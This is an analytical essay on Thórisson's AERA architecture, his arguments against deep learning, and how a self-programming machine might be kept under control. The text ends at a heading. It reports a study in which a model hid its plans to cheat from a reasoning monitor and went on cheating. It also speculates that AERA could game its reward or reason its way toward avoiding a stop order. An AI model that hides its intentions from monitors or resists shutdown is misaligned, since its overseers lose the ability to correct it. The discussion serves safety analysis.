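# Kristinn Thórisson on safe, controllable and trustworthy general intelligence

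## Thórisson's research programme and the terms he uses

Kristinn R. Thórisson is an Icelandic researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who has worked for about two decades on machines that write most of their own program. He took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1996, with a thesis on computer characters that converse face to face with people, and has been a professor at Reykjavik University since 2004. There he co-founded and formerly co-directed the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA). He also founded the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) and was its managing director in 2014, when Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. The interview is titled *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*. On his university home page, Thórisson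 gives his title at IIIM as founding director.

Throughout his work, Thórisson maintains that the neural networks behind today's AI will not lead to general intelligence. He also believes that a machine built from explicit statements of cause and effect could act on its own for long periods and still keep within limits set by its designers. He bases both views on a particular idea of what intelligence is and on one working system, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), which he designed with Eric Nivel and others.

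He takes his definition of general intelligence from the AI researcher Pei Wang: "to adapt with insufficient knowledge and limited resources". In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the technical report on AERA, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) reason that such a machine always has incomplete knowledge of its surroundings, and never has the time, memory or computing power to work out the best possible action. Its designers can therefore ask only for its best effort. It may also act differently when a situation recurs, because it has learned something in the meantime. Nivel and colleagues accept this and rule out missions that need strictly deterministic behaviour. They wanted practical controllers for robots, power grids, cars and industrial plants, and did not try to copy the brain.

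On this view, generality comes in degrees, and the report ranks learners by what they can learn. At the lowest level, a system learns a small part of one task. At higher levels, it learns one whole task that nobody described to it beforehand, such as moving furniture between offices, and then several such tasks, in new situations and new kinds of environment. A machine could get some way up this ranking and still be much less capable than a person.

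### Why he gave up building minds by hand

Thórisson divides AI into constructionist and constructivist, and his home page warns readers not to confuse the two terms. People build constructionist AI by hand. Programmers choose the domain, specify the situations and tasks, and write the modules, and whatever the system learns stays within the limits they set. A constructivist system starts from a small specification and builds most of its own knowledge and program, including skills that its designers did not foresee. The word "constructivist" alludes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their own knowledge.

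Thórisson had been a constructionist for nearly twenty years. His Constructionist Design Methodology helped teams join many separate modules into one large system, and it worked well for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO and for economic simulations. He and Nivel then asked what a machine would need to keep learning unrelated things after it left the lab, without a designer's help. In a constructionist system, a programmer picks the tasks worth doing, decides which inputs and outputs matter for each, and arranges the training. A machine on its own would have to do all of this, as well as break goals into subgoals, carry skills from one task to another and judge whether its own methods work. Thórisson told Muehlhauser that no amount of redesign would extend his method this far, and that constructionist methods as a whole were "grossly insufficient".

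Another of his reasons was that attention, learning and reasoning affect nearly everything a mind does, so a team cannot easily write each as a separate module and add it later. He also reasoned that when only the designer knows a program's purpose, the program cannot examine how it reaches its goals and so cannot look for better ways to reach them. In the abstract of a 2012 paper, included in *Selected Publications & Presentations*, Thórisson writes that in practice hand-built systems work in limited domains and break easily.

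Thórisson makes a good case that an independent machine must take over jobs that programmers do now. He does not establish that only a self-constructing architecture can do this, and he calls that part a hypothesis himself. He also used the term "constructionist" very broadly in 2014, applying it to every approach to AI then available, including neural networks. His idea had a forerunner in Gary Drescher's work from 1989. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review article, discusses the two together and reports Thórisson's claimed addition, that the whole architecture should grow from a seed.

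### What he means by autonomy

Nivel and Thórisson require an autonomous system to be "operationally and semantically closed". This is a much stricter requirement than engineers often use when they call a machine autonomous because it runs for a while without supervision.

Operational closure means that the system maintains its own parts. Its own operation continually adds components and deletes those that perform poorly. A program could meet this condition by reshuffling itself at random, so the definition also requires semantic closure, which means that the system reorganises itself for a purpose. To do that, it needs a description of its own structure that it can read, analyse and rewrite. Thórisson calls this ability reflection.

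The behaviour of such a system comes entirely from its own operation and goals, so no operator can steer it directly. People can only give it instructions, which it weighs against what it already knows, much as a person would. Nivel and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, because the system's mission constrains it, its knowledge and computing power are finite, and it can never rewrite certain parts of itself, including those that manage its motivations.

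The name AERA comes from the ideas autocatalytic (the system produces its own components), endogenous (its behaviour comes from within) and reflective. OpenAERA's home page, *Welcome to AERA*, now also expands the name as Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture.

### How AERA works

Designers start AERA with a seed. For a robot hand, the seed would hold the basic commands (move, grab, release), the categories of sensor data, a few starter models and one or more drives. A drive is a top-level goal, such as the report's example "keep operating successfully", and may be too abstract for any sensor to confirm. So the seed also contains hand-written models that tie each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner.

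AERA's knowledge consists of small facts and small models. Each fact has a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a time interval during which it holds. A causal model has a left-hand pattern, a right-hand pattern and some equations, called guards, that compute the values on one side from the values on the other. In 2013, the guards handled only linear functions. The model predicts that when something like the left-hand pattern occurs, something like the right-hand pattern will follow. Other models can attach conditions to it by predicting that it will succeed or fail in given circumstances.

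AERA runs its models forwards and backwards at the same time. An observation that matches a model's left-hand pattern produces a prediction shaped like the right-hand pattern when the model runs forwards. A goal that matches the right-hand pattern produces a subgoal shaped like the left-hand pattern when the model runs backwards. Subgoals pass from model to model until one is a command that the hardware can carry out. Before it commits to a subgoal, AERA simulates the consequences, if time allows, and checks for conflict with more valuable goals.

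Learning starts with surprise. When a prediction fails, or when the system reaches a goal that no model predicted it would reach, AERA searches its recent inputs for something that came earlier and builds candidate models from it. Nivel and colleagues are frank that this is closer to guessing than to proving. The candidates then live or die by their record:

reliability = correct predictions ÷ (all predictions + 1)

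The extra 1 lowers the scores of models with few attempts. A model that has been right once in one attempt scores only 0.5, while one that has been right 99 times in 99 scores 0.99. When a model's reliability drops below a threshold, AERA stops using it but keeps silently checking its predictions in case its reliability recovers. If it drops below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

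An event that reliably comes before another will pass this test whether or not it causes the other, so a model described as "causal" may not capture a cause. The test becomes harder to pass once AERA acts on a model, because AERA then produces the supposed cause itself and observes whether the effect follows. Even so, Nivel and colleagues concede that the system has difficulty with hidden causes.

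No machine has time to run every model on every input, so AERA ranks these jobs by priority, which the group calls attention. A job moves up the list when its deadline is near, when its input is likely to be true, and when its model serves valuable goals. Jobs at the bottom have to wait, and many expire before they are run.

An invented illustration shows the parts together. A robot hand on a rail stands at position 0, a cup stands at position 10, and the goal is to have the cup at position 30. Suppose that AERA already has these models:

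- **Moving:** a move by *d* takes the hand from position *p* to *p* + *d*.
- **Grabbing:** a grab leaves the cup in the hand, provided that hand and cup are in the same place.
- **Carrying:** a move by *d* takes the cup from *p* to *p* + *d*, provided that the hand holds it.

AERA works backwards from the goal of having the cup at 30. The carrying model gives the subgoal of moving by 20 with the cup in the hand. Because the hand is empty, the grabbing model gives the subgoal of grabbing the cup, which requires the hand to be at 10. The moving model turns that requirement into a command to move by 10. As AERA issues its commands, it runs the same models forwards to predict where the hand will be and what it will hold. If each of the three models has a reliability of 0.9, the likelihood of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

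Now suppose the cup is wet and slips. The grabbing model had been right 9 times out of 9, which gave it a score of 9/10. After the failure its score is 9/11, or about 0.82. AERA looks for what came before the failure, finds the wet surface and adds a condition that a grab should fail when the surface is wet. It may just as easily add an irrelevant condition, such as a lamp being on. If later grabs succeed with the lamp on, the lamp condition makes repeated wrong predictions and AERA deletes it.

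OpenAERA's *Examples* describes a similar, real demonstration. A hand holding a cube has to move a sphere to a target position. It releases the cube where the sphere lies, then tries to grab the sphere and fails. AERA generates several possible explanations for the failure and rules out the wrong ones by repeatedly grabbing and releasing. On the next attempt, it releases the cube somewhere else before fetching the sphere.

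People still build much of AERA by hand, including the program that runs the models, the procedures for extracting new ones, the templates for the guard equations, the sensors and the starter models. In Thórisson's terms, this part of AERA is constructionist. The stock of models, however, grows, and according to the report it is expected to number in the thousands in a deployed system.

### The S1 experiment

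The main test of AERA came out of HUMANOBS, a project that the European Union funded from 2009 to 2012. An AERA agent called S1 had to learn to take part in a conversation by watching two people talk. The people saw each other on screen as avatars, with a table of objects between them. Motion trackers recorded their heads and arms, and software extracted their words, their pauses and the pitch of their voices. S1 received all of this in real time and afterwards replaced one of them, sometimes as interviewer and sometimes as interviewee. Nivel and colleagues first ran a pilot with blocks, then an interview about recycling.

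| | Pilot | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Asking for blocks and putting them in place | Mock television interview about recycling |
| Objects | Three cubes, two spheres | Can, glass bottle, plastic bottle, cardboard box, newspaper, wooden cube |
| Language | Fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes (17 turns) | About 20 hours (8,000 turns) |
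| Errors afterwards, both roles | 0 | 0 |

S1 began with a few goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which the designers defined as hearing "thank you" or a new question. From the interviews it learned to put words in the right order, to point at or pick up the object under discussion, to take turns without long gaps, and to match answers to questions. The team also analysed timing statistically and found the same question-and-answer rhythm whether S1 or a second human took part, though the more complex patterns were more common between two humans.

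The most interesting result came when S1 interrupted a human it was interviewing. S1 had previously observed an interviewer cut the interviewee short as a time limit approached. This time the human deliberately answered the first questions slowly, which S1 had never observed anyone do, and S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun. A system that only replayed recorded sequences would have had nothing to trigger an interruption at that point.

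Still, the test was very narrow. S1 talked with people it had already watched, in sessions lasting tens of minutes on one topic, while a filter removed every word outside the permitted hundred. In the pilot, those people were two of the system's developers. The team checked the videos for errors itself and found none. Nivel and colleagues expected the skills to carry over to a wider audience but reported no trials with strangers or with a different kind of task. S1 also didn't use AERA's facilities for modelling and controlling its own processing, so we can learn little from the experiment about self-improvement beyond adding and deleting models.

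The time spent learning by observation rose by a factor of nearly 500 between the pilot and the interview, mostly because the sentences were more varied, according to the report. A hundred words is a tiny vocabulary, and Nivel and colleagues wrote that it was too early to say whether their approach would scale.

Work on AERA has continued since then, with funding from Cisco Systems starting in 2019. Eberding and Thórisson (2023) addressed imprecise sensors and actuators in *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty*. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) added a mechanism that uses analogy to propose new causal models in unfamiliar situations, which the 2013 system could not do. Independent tests are harder to find. Thórisson is an author of every paper listed under evaluation and demonstration on OpenAERA's *Publications* page, and several of these papers are about how to test such systems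 in general. OpenAERA publishes the source code, so an outside group could run its own tests. The project's home page claims that AERA-based agents, unlike contemporary AI, excel at situations their programmers could not anticipate, but so far the evidence from the S1 interview and the hand with its cube and sphere supports only a small part of that claim.

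## Why he does not expect general intelligence from deep learning

Thórisson's case against deep learning is separate from AERA, and he could be right that neural networks will not lead to general intelligence even if AERA failed completely. An artificial neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little, over many examples, until the formula's outputs are close to the desired ones. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, and a large language model is one trained to predict text. Thórisson calls all of this "contemporary AI".

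Thórisson makes his case most fully in *Laughable Madness*, an essay he wrote after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in November 2024. The commission wanted a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Thórisson replied that it had misunderstood the concept of AGI. He defines general intelligence as the ability to adapt to the unfamiliar, and by that definition a system could outdo experts at many tasks and still adapt badly to an unfamiliar one.

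Four of his arguments are about what neural networks can do. A fifth is about whether anyone should trust them, and it could hold even if they prove capable of nearly everything.

### Building without a theory

Thórisson points out that the original Manhattan Project funded physics that scientists had already tested. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of intelligence. He expects a theory to explain the mechanisms behind the whole phenomenon in enough detail to yield predictions that could fail. By that standard, he calls most theories of intelligence "proto-theories at best", and he finds even Pei Wang's, which he admires, a little patchy. He compares people who scale up neural networks to alchemists in the 1100s, who had impressive tools but did not know what matter was made of.

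He has made the same complaint for years. In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Henry Minsky, co-founder of the company Leela AI, call for a stronger theoretical basis than the one AI inherited from computer science (Thórisson and Minsky, 2022). They propose ten "defeasible axioms" of intelligence. In *IWSSL*, his introduction to the same volume, Thórisson (2022) describes these axioms as disprovable claims meant to draw young researchers towards the field's harder problems.

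He is right that no such theory exists, but it doesn't follow that builders need one. Engineers ran steam engines for about a century before thermodynamics explained them, and evolution produced human brains without any theory. The alchemists failed because chemical reactions cannot turn one element into another. With a theory, they would have known to stop, but they still could not have turned lead into gold. So the comparison works only if neural networks are as unsuited to intelligence as furnaces are to making gold, which is what he has to show.

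Scaling also has some support, more than the alchemists had but much less than physics gave the Manhattan Project. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (2025) describes a common view among AI researchers that the fundamental breakthroughs have already happened and that any missing ideas matter little compared with the scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how a network's error falls as it gets more data, weights and computing power. They do not explain why the error falls or which abilities will appear as it does.

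There may also be no simple theory of general intelligence to find. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, a MIRI paper by Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, treats it as an open question how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics. If they mostly don't, anyone waiting for such a theory could wait forever. Thórisson and his colleagues did not wait for one, and built AERA on theories that he considers incomplete.

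### Learning from what people write

Language models learn from writing, which Thórisson calls a side product of intelligence. He doubts that anyone could work back from the product to the process, and compares the attempt to "producing a fryer solely from a fried egg". He also says that a network goes from input to output in a single pass and then does nothing, and that thinking does not work this way.

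However, a model needs only a process that gives the right answers, even if it isn't the human one. Learning to predict text can push it towards such a process. Suppose a network sees a million correct sums of two six-digit numbers. There are about 810 billion such pairs, so it has seen roughly one in 810,000. It can't have memorised the rest, so if it gets them right it must contain some way of adding, which may be quite different from a schoolchild's. Text is also a better record of the process behind it than an egg is of frying, because people often write down their reasons, mistakes and corrections.

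Thórisson's own experiment counts against his argument here. S1 learned to interview from two people's words and gestures, without access to their thoughts. If a machine can learn a skill from outward behaviour, the fried egg example cannot be a general objection to learning this way. He would have to show that neural networks in particular cannot do it.

His description of networks is also out of date. Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for OpenAI's September 2026 model, credits the model's abilities partly to heavy investment in this training.

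He made the point better in 2024, in the German edition of MIT Technology Review. "True understanding comes from interaction and experimentation," he said, according to IIIM's *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?* This is a serious objection to a system that only reads, but it has less force against one that writes a program, runs it, looks at the error and tries again.

### Learning after the lab

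Thórisson writes in the Manhattan Project essay that neural networks "can't be trusted to change after they leave the lab". Developers usually freeze a network's weights before they release it. If training continued, new material could overwrite what the network learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Thórisson instead wants what he calls cumulative learning, in which a system uses what it knows to learn more without damaging its existing skills. People learn this way. He told MIT Technology Review that when we find we have misunderstood something, we seldom start from scratch, and instead correct the part that was wrong.

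This argument follows closely from his definition. If intelligence is adaptation, a system that stops adapting on release isn't generally intelligent, whatever else it can do. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) take the same position in *The Holon System*. They count deep learning as a "deployed regression model", a fitted formula used as it stands, and maintain that such a model cannot meet their criterion for general intelligence.

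But the weights are only one part of a product like GPT-6 Astra. The model also works from the text in its context, which can include everything it has tried so far, and it can save notes and programs for later. ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly this ability by having a system explore unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said on OpenAI's launch page that the model beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels, and that it had become more efficient at learning to solve new environments. This is a fair example of adapting to new tasks with limited knowledge, which Thórisson's definition requires.

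A model that adapts within an ARC-AGI-3 game is still adapting on a small scale. When the game ends, the model loses what it worked out unless something outside the weights records it. The scores don't measure whether a model could spend a year in a job and get steadily better at it, as a person would.

Thórisson's institute, IIIM, collaborated with Cisco on Ethosight, a video analysis system that works around frozen weights. It adds a reasoning component to neural networks so that its analysis improves as it processes more video. *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson* describes it as possibly the first system of its kind to demonstrate cumulative learning. If so, the argument holds for a neural network on its own, but not for every system that contains one.

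### Correlation and cause

Thórisson's deepest objection is that neural networks learn which things occur together, not which things cause others. In Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence*, he says the networks "cannot reliably separate spurious correlation from causally-dependent correlation", even when their training data includes causal information. As a result, he says, they cannot tell us when they are making things up.

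A made-up weather record shows the difficulty. Over 100 days, a barometer reads low on 30, and 27 of those bring storms. It reads high on the other 70, and 7 of those bring storms. Now suppose that someone pushes the needle to "low" by hand on a randomly chosen day:

P(storm, given that the needle reads low) = 27/30 = 0.9

P(storm, given that someone pushed the needle to low) = 34/100 = 0.34

Pushing the needle does not change the weather, so the chance of a storm stays at its overall average. We cannot learn this from the record alone. If barometers caused storms, the figures for the 100 days could be the same, but the second answer would be 0.9. More days of the same kind of record would not help. We need either an experiment or prior knowledge of how barometers work.

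OpenAERA goes further, claiming that a system that does not represent causes cannot explain itself, transfer knowledge between tasks, reason about what would have happened otherwise or, in general, understand anything. IIIM's technical report of May 2026, *Better Machine Intelligence*, applies the argument to jobs. In his announcement of the report, *New IIIM Report*, Thórisson writes that AI cannot yet take the jobs of a large part of the population "because most tasks cannot be performed by statistical information alone".

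The barometer problem is real, but it applies to any learner that only observes, whether it stores its knowledge in weights or in explicit models. AERA faces it too. Thórisson writes in a 2020 abstract that learning must start from observed correlations and analogy, and AERA gets past them by acting and observing the results. A language model that can run experiments can do the same, and it has also been trained on many descriptions of other people's experiments, including experiments with barometers. The main difference is that AERA writes its causal models in a form that people can inspect. This is a big advantage for trust, but Thórisson tends not to distinguish it from the separate question of whether a system needs inspectable models to be capable.

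Thórisson also faces the opposite objection, that computers cannot understand anything at all. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) makes this argument, drawing on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any of it. Anyone who accepts the argument will deny that AERA understands anything, just as they will for GPT-6 Astra. Thórisson can reply that understanding depends on what a system can predict, explain and achieve. But then he has to judge neural networks by the same standard, and what they can achieve has changed a lot since 2024.

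### What the models of 2026 can do

In a note to the Manhattan Project essay, Thórisson calls even the best language models of the time, GPT-4 among them, "incapable" of very simple games, and gives tic-tac-toe as his example. His source is Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*. They explained the rules of several simple games to OpenAI's models, drew the boards in plain text and gave no examples. In the board games, the models always moved first, against an opponent that played at random. These are each model's best results across several settings for how much randomness its answers contain:

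| Percentage of games won or answers correct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53 | 77 | 92 |
| Connect Four | 76 | 80 | 80 |
| Battleship | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Recognising shapes | 37 | 92 | 97 |
| Designing a valid Lego structure | 1 | 2 | 36 |

"Incapable" is too strong for a model that won 77% of its games, though that is a poor score against random moves, since perfect play wins 99.6%. Battleship would have been a better example, as GPT-4o won no games because it kept making wrong moves. Carvalho and colleagues reasonably concluded that the models they tested had limited ability to generalise in strategy and spatial reasoning. But it was risky to infer a permanent limit from those models. In the table, GPT-4o designed valid Lego structures 36% of the time, compared with 2% for its predecessor.

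The same note says that neural networks don't generalise very well, "if at all", beyond the human-made data they learn from. This has turned out to be wrong. In May 2026, the month of IIIM's report, an OpenAI model disproved the main conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI's *Milestone* page records. AI systems have since settled many other open problems. No human text contained these answers, so the models cannot have been repeating them.

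Thórisson also predicted that a huge AGI project built on current methods would deliver "a linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI. Leaving aside Congress's project, companies kept scaling and refining the same family of methods, and two years later it is hard to defend calling the results disappointing.

Mathematics is a favourable case for these models, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. A proof also contains no causes in Thórisson's sense, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model can work out why a machine broke down. Ordinary research work is a better test, and the results there are much less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded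 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In October, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

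These are roughly the weaknesses Thórisson would predict, since he has long maintained that a general learner must examine and revise its own methods. But they don't show that his explanation is right. A shortage of causal models might produce such failures, but so might training that rewards quick, plausible answers. If the cause is the training, developers may be able to fix these failures without changing the architecture. Others share his doubts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end.

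His statement about "most tasks" is hard to test because it depends on what he means by "statistical information". If the term covers everything a neural network learns, the statement is already false for many desk tasks, and the evidence from OpenAI and Epoch doesn't settle whether it is true for the rest. If he means only correlations in data that somebody else collected, he may well be right, but that description no longer fits models that learn by trial and error and use tools.

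The evidence of 2026 has weakened his fried egg argument more than his other three arguments about capability. The field still lacks a theory, as it did in 2024, but this has not held developers back as he expected. His point about learning after release still has force over months and years, though not within a single task. The evidence on his argument about causes is limited, because the most impressive results come from mathematics.

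### Opacity and trust

None of this progress made the networks easier to interpret. In *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Thórisson observes that it has proven hard to explain, briefly and at a useful level of detail, how a network reached a conclusion. He suspects this is largely because networks cannot represent causes. People affected by a system want to know why it did one thing and not another, and its designers need the same information to trace mistakes and prevent new ones. In the May 2026 announcement, he concludes that opaque AI is difficult to govern and recommends moving away from it as far as possible.

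Society governs some things whose inner workings it cannot see. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows, because trials have shown what the drugs do, and employers manage staff whose brains they cannot inspect. Whether society can govern an opaque system therefore depends on how well the system can be tested and monitored from outside.

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. For a while this seemed to offer something better than outside tests, but it proved fragile. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), a team led from OpenAI, tested it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, while a second model read its reasoning and penalised any plan to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to leave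 its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

This is good evidence for Thórisson's view. A language model's written reasoning is one more output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In AERA, the explanation for a command is the chain of models that produced it from a goal, so the explanation and the behaviour cannot diverge in this way. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, and recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the written reasoning during training so that it remains useful. This works only as long as every developer follows the rule and no other pressure has the same effect.

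In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that accelerating AI progress is creating new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Thórisson's warning about the opacity of neural networks fits awkwardly with his claim that they will never amount to much. If that claim is right, their opacity is a nuisance that matters mostly where people rely on them too heavily. The warning becomes much more serious if he is wrong, because people will then give these systems more and more important work. The evidence of 2026 suggests that he is wrong.

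The size of the resulting code is a problem for his remedy. According to Computer Weekly, S1 started with two pages of code and wrote more than 100 more for its hundred-word recycling interview. A person can read any line of that code and see what it does. A system with the range of GPT-6 Astra would presumably need vastly more code, and nobody has shown that people could still follow how millions of readable pieces work together.

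## How he proposes to keep a self-programming machine under control

People may be unable to control a machine even if they can read all its code. AERA constantly adds and deletes models, so its designers need something about it to stay fixed. Nivel and colleagues limit its autonomy with finite resources, a mission, and a ban on rewriting the parts that manage motivation. Finite resources offer little safety, because an owner can buy more computers, so control depends on the other two limits.

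The system is given its mission as drives, which can express constraints as well as goals. A delivery robot, for example, might have one drive to deliver parcels and another to stay off the road. The system is not allowed to rewrite its motivations because it might then get around such constraints.

### What fixed drives can and cannot prevent

The ban matters because a machine that could change its goals as it learned might end up pursuing something nobody chose. AERA also has a less obvious protection, which is to cancel a goal's subgoals when that goal succeeds or fails. A robot that is looking for a ladder in order to change a light bulb should stop looking once the new bulb is in.

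But a fixed goal can be the wrong goal. For S1, the interviewing agent, hearing "thank you" counted as having pleased the interviewer. An agent with more options might find a way to get thanked without answering anything and still meet that goal. Because the agent is not allowed to rewrite its goal, the mistake would remain until someone corrected it from outside.

A drive can also stay fixed and still lose out to another. When a step towards one goal threatens a second goal, AERA cancels the step only if the second goal has the higher expected value:

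urgency = 1 − time left ÷ (longest time left in the system + *U*)

expected value = urgency × likelihood

Here *U* is a small positive number. In an invented example, the delivery robot has 10 seconds left to deliver a parcel and a constraint to stay off the road for the next 100 seconds. If *U* is 1 second, the delivery has an urgency of 1 − 10/101, or about 0.90, and the constraint has an urgency of 1 − 100/101, or about 0.01. If both have a likelihood of 0.9, their expected values are about 0.81 and 0.009, so the robot takes the shortcut across the road.

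Designers could avoid this by giving the constraint a very short deadline and renewing it constantly, or by adjusting the starting likelihood they set for each drive. They would have to think of doing this themselves, because the formula has no term for how bad a failure would be. Nivel and colleagues also list lowering the priority of some drives as a way to cope when the system is overloaded, and a designer would want to exempt the safety constraints from that.

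The S1 experiments used fixed drives but did not test the ban on changing them. S1 could move its hands, pick things up, point and speak, but none of these actions let it interfere with its own motivations. A machine with general access to computers might be able to edit its own files from outside the program, and a rule inside the program would not stop it.

### Correcting it or switching it off

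People can only instruct AERA indirectly, so it receives an order to stop as one more observation, and whether it obeys depends on its models and drives. If it has learned that obeying leads to rewards from its owner, it will probably obey. If it has a drive to "keep operating successfully" and a model predicting that the order will end its operation, it could reason backward from that drive, as it does from every goal, and form a subgoal of avoiding the order. Nivel and colleagues don't discuss this case.

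Designers could make obedience a separate drive, but it would then compete with the other drives in the calculation described above, unless the designers gave it special treatment.

Engineers could still cut the power or put limits into the motors, which sit outside AERA's program. AERA's design already allows for a device doing less than it was commanded to do, since each device reports the command it actually carried out. Engineers could also pause the program and delete a bad model by hand, which is much easier with small, separate models than with the weights of a neural network, but AERA might learn the same model again if its surroundings had not changed.

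Bounded autonomy restricts how the machine can change itself but gives its owners little direct control over what it does next, so it is important for them to know why it does things.

### Why a learner would have to explain things to itself

In his 2021 paper, Thórisson proposes the explanation hypothesis, which is that a machine can achieve general learning without a teacher only if it generates explanations for itself. He bases this on relations, reasoning and reflection.

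A good explanation describes how the parts of a thing relate to one another and to their surroundings, especially what causes what. For example, flamingos are pink because they eat plants rich in carotene, and anyone can test this by changing a flamingo's diet. Reasoning is also needed because nobody can test everything. Someone who has taken one sip from a full cup of coffee can infer that there is some left, because the cup doesn't leak and a sip is less than a cupful.

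The learner needs reflection because its first guesses about anything new are often wrong, and many contradict one another. To choose between two guesses, it has to pick them out from the rest of its knowledge, inspect them and find reasons to prefer one. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such reasons an explanation, and concludes that general learning requires explanation.

This is persuasive partly because the definition is so broad. Thórisson accepts that a rabbit learning its way round a forest must explain things to itself in this sense, even though it may have no access to the process. If a rabbit can do this, it is hard to see why a neural network that comes to favour better guesses could not. He answers that networks cannot single out one piece of their knowledge and examine it. Experiments would have to settle whether that is true, and he leaves them to future research.

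Even if the hypothesis is right, people may not benefit from these explanations. A rabbit's internal reasons don't help someone who wants to know why it ran. Thórisson says that explaining things to others is not the topic of his paper. To control the machine, people also have to be able to inspect its reasons, as they can in AERA.

### Asking the machine why it did something

Each time AERA makes a prediction, it records the input, the output and the model that connected them. In the cup example, someone can use the models to trace why the robot hand moved to position 10. The goal was to have the cup at 30, the hand can carry the cup there only while holding it, and it can grab the cup only where the cup is, at 10. They can also run the models to see why the hand didn't go straight to 30. The models predict that the hand would be empty at 30 and the cup would still be at 10.

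AERA used this explanation to decide what to do. Without the grabbing model, it would have had no reason to send the hand to 10. An explanation made up afterwards plays no part in the decision, so it can be sincere and still wrong, as when someone who bought a car for its colour later tells friends they chose it for its brakes.

A person may not be able to follow an explanation even when it is accurate. A chain of 400 models about motor timing could be exactly what made a robot move its arm and still mean nothing to the nurse next to the robot. Someone would have to shorten the chain and put it into words, and might leave out something important.

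An explanation can also correctly identify why the machine acted even when the machine's reason is mistaken. If AERA has wrongly learned that grabs fail when a lamp is on, it will avoid grabbing while it is on, and the lamp is its actual reason. The explanation still helps an engineer, who now knows which model to delete.

The chain leaves out anything AERA did not process. If a robot hits a chair because the job of processing the chair was too far down the queue, its plan will not mention the chair. AERA does periodically measure how many jobs it has cancelled and at what priority, which would give an investigator a starting point.

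Thórisson's group has worked on self-explanation for several years. *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis that Thórisson supervised, dealt with what a system needs to generate explanations on its own. A year later, Thórisson, Rörbeck and two colleagues proposed judging a system's explanations by whether they uncover hidden patterns, pick out the causal chains that matter and expose wrong background assumptions. They briefly described AERA as an implemented system that can explain both its behaviour and what it has learned. A good test would be whether outsiders given such explanations could predict what AERA does next.

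The next step was *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024), which treats a plan as a claim that the system has to defend. Anything that would make the plan fail counts as an attack, and the plan survives if the system finds a counterattack to each one. The explanation is the whole set of arguments that survive together.

In their example, an agent sets off along a path to a water hole to avoid going thirsty. It sees a dark shape ahead and has seen a snake nearby before. The possible snake is an attack on the plan, so the agent throws a stone to see whether the shape moves. If asked why, it can answer that if the shape stays still, it is not a snake and the agent can carry on to the water. The agent only has to replan the part of the trip that the snake affects.

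The snake is a worked example, and Eberding and colleagues report no experiment. They had adapted existing argumentation software to AERA's notation so that AERA's display tool could draw the graphs, and were still integrating the method into AERA. They also wrote that AERA did not at that time handle several conflicting goals, although the 2013 report gives rules for doing so. This is a serious gap because AERA's safety constraints are goals.

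Eberding and colleagues expect it would be easy to feed the system made-up facts and see how its plan changes. This could be more useful for control than any explanation given after the machine has acted, because an engineer could find out how the machine would respond to an order to stop, before anyone needed to give that order.

### Whether people could still read the whole system

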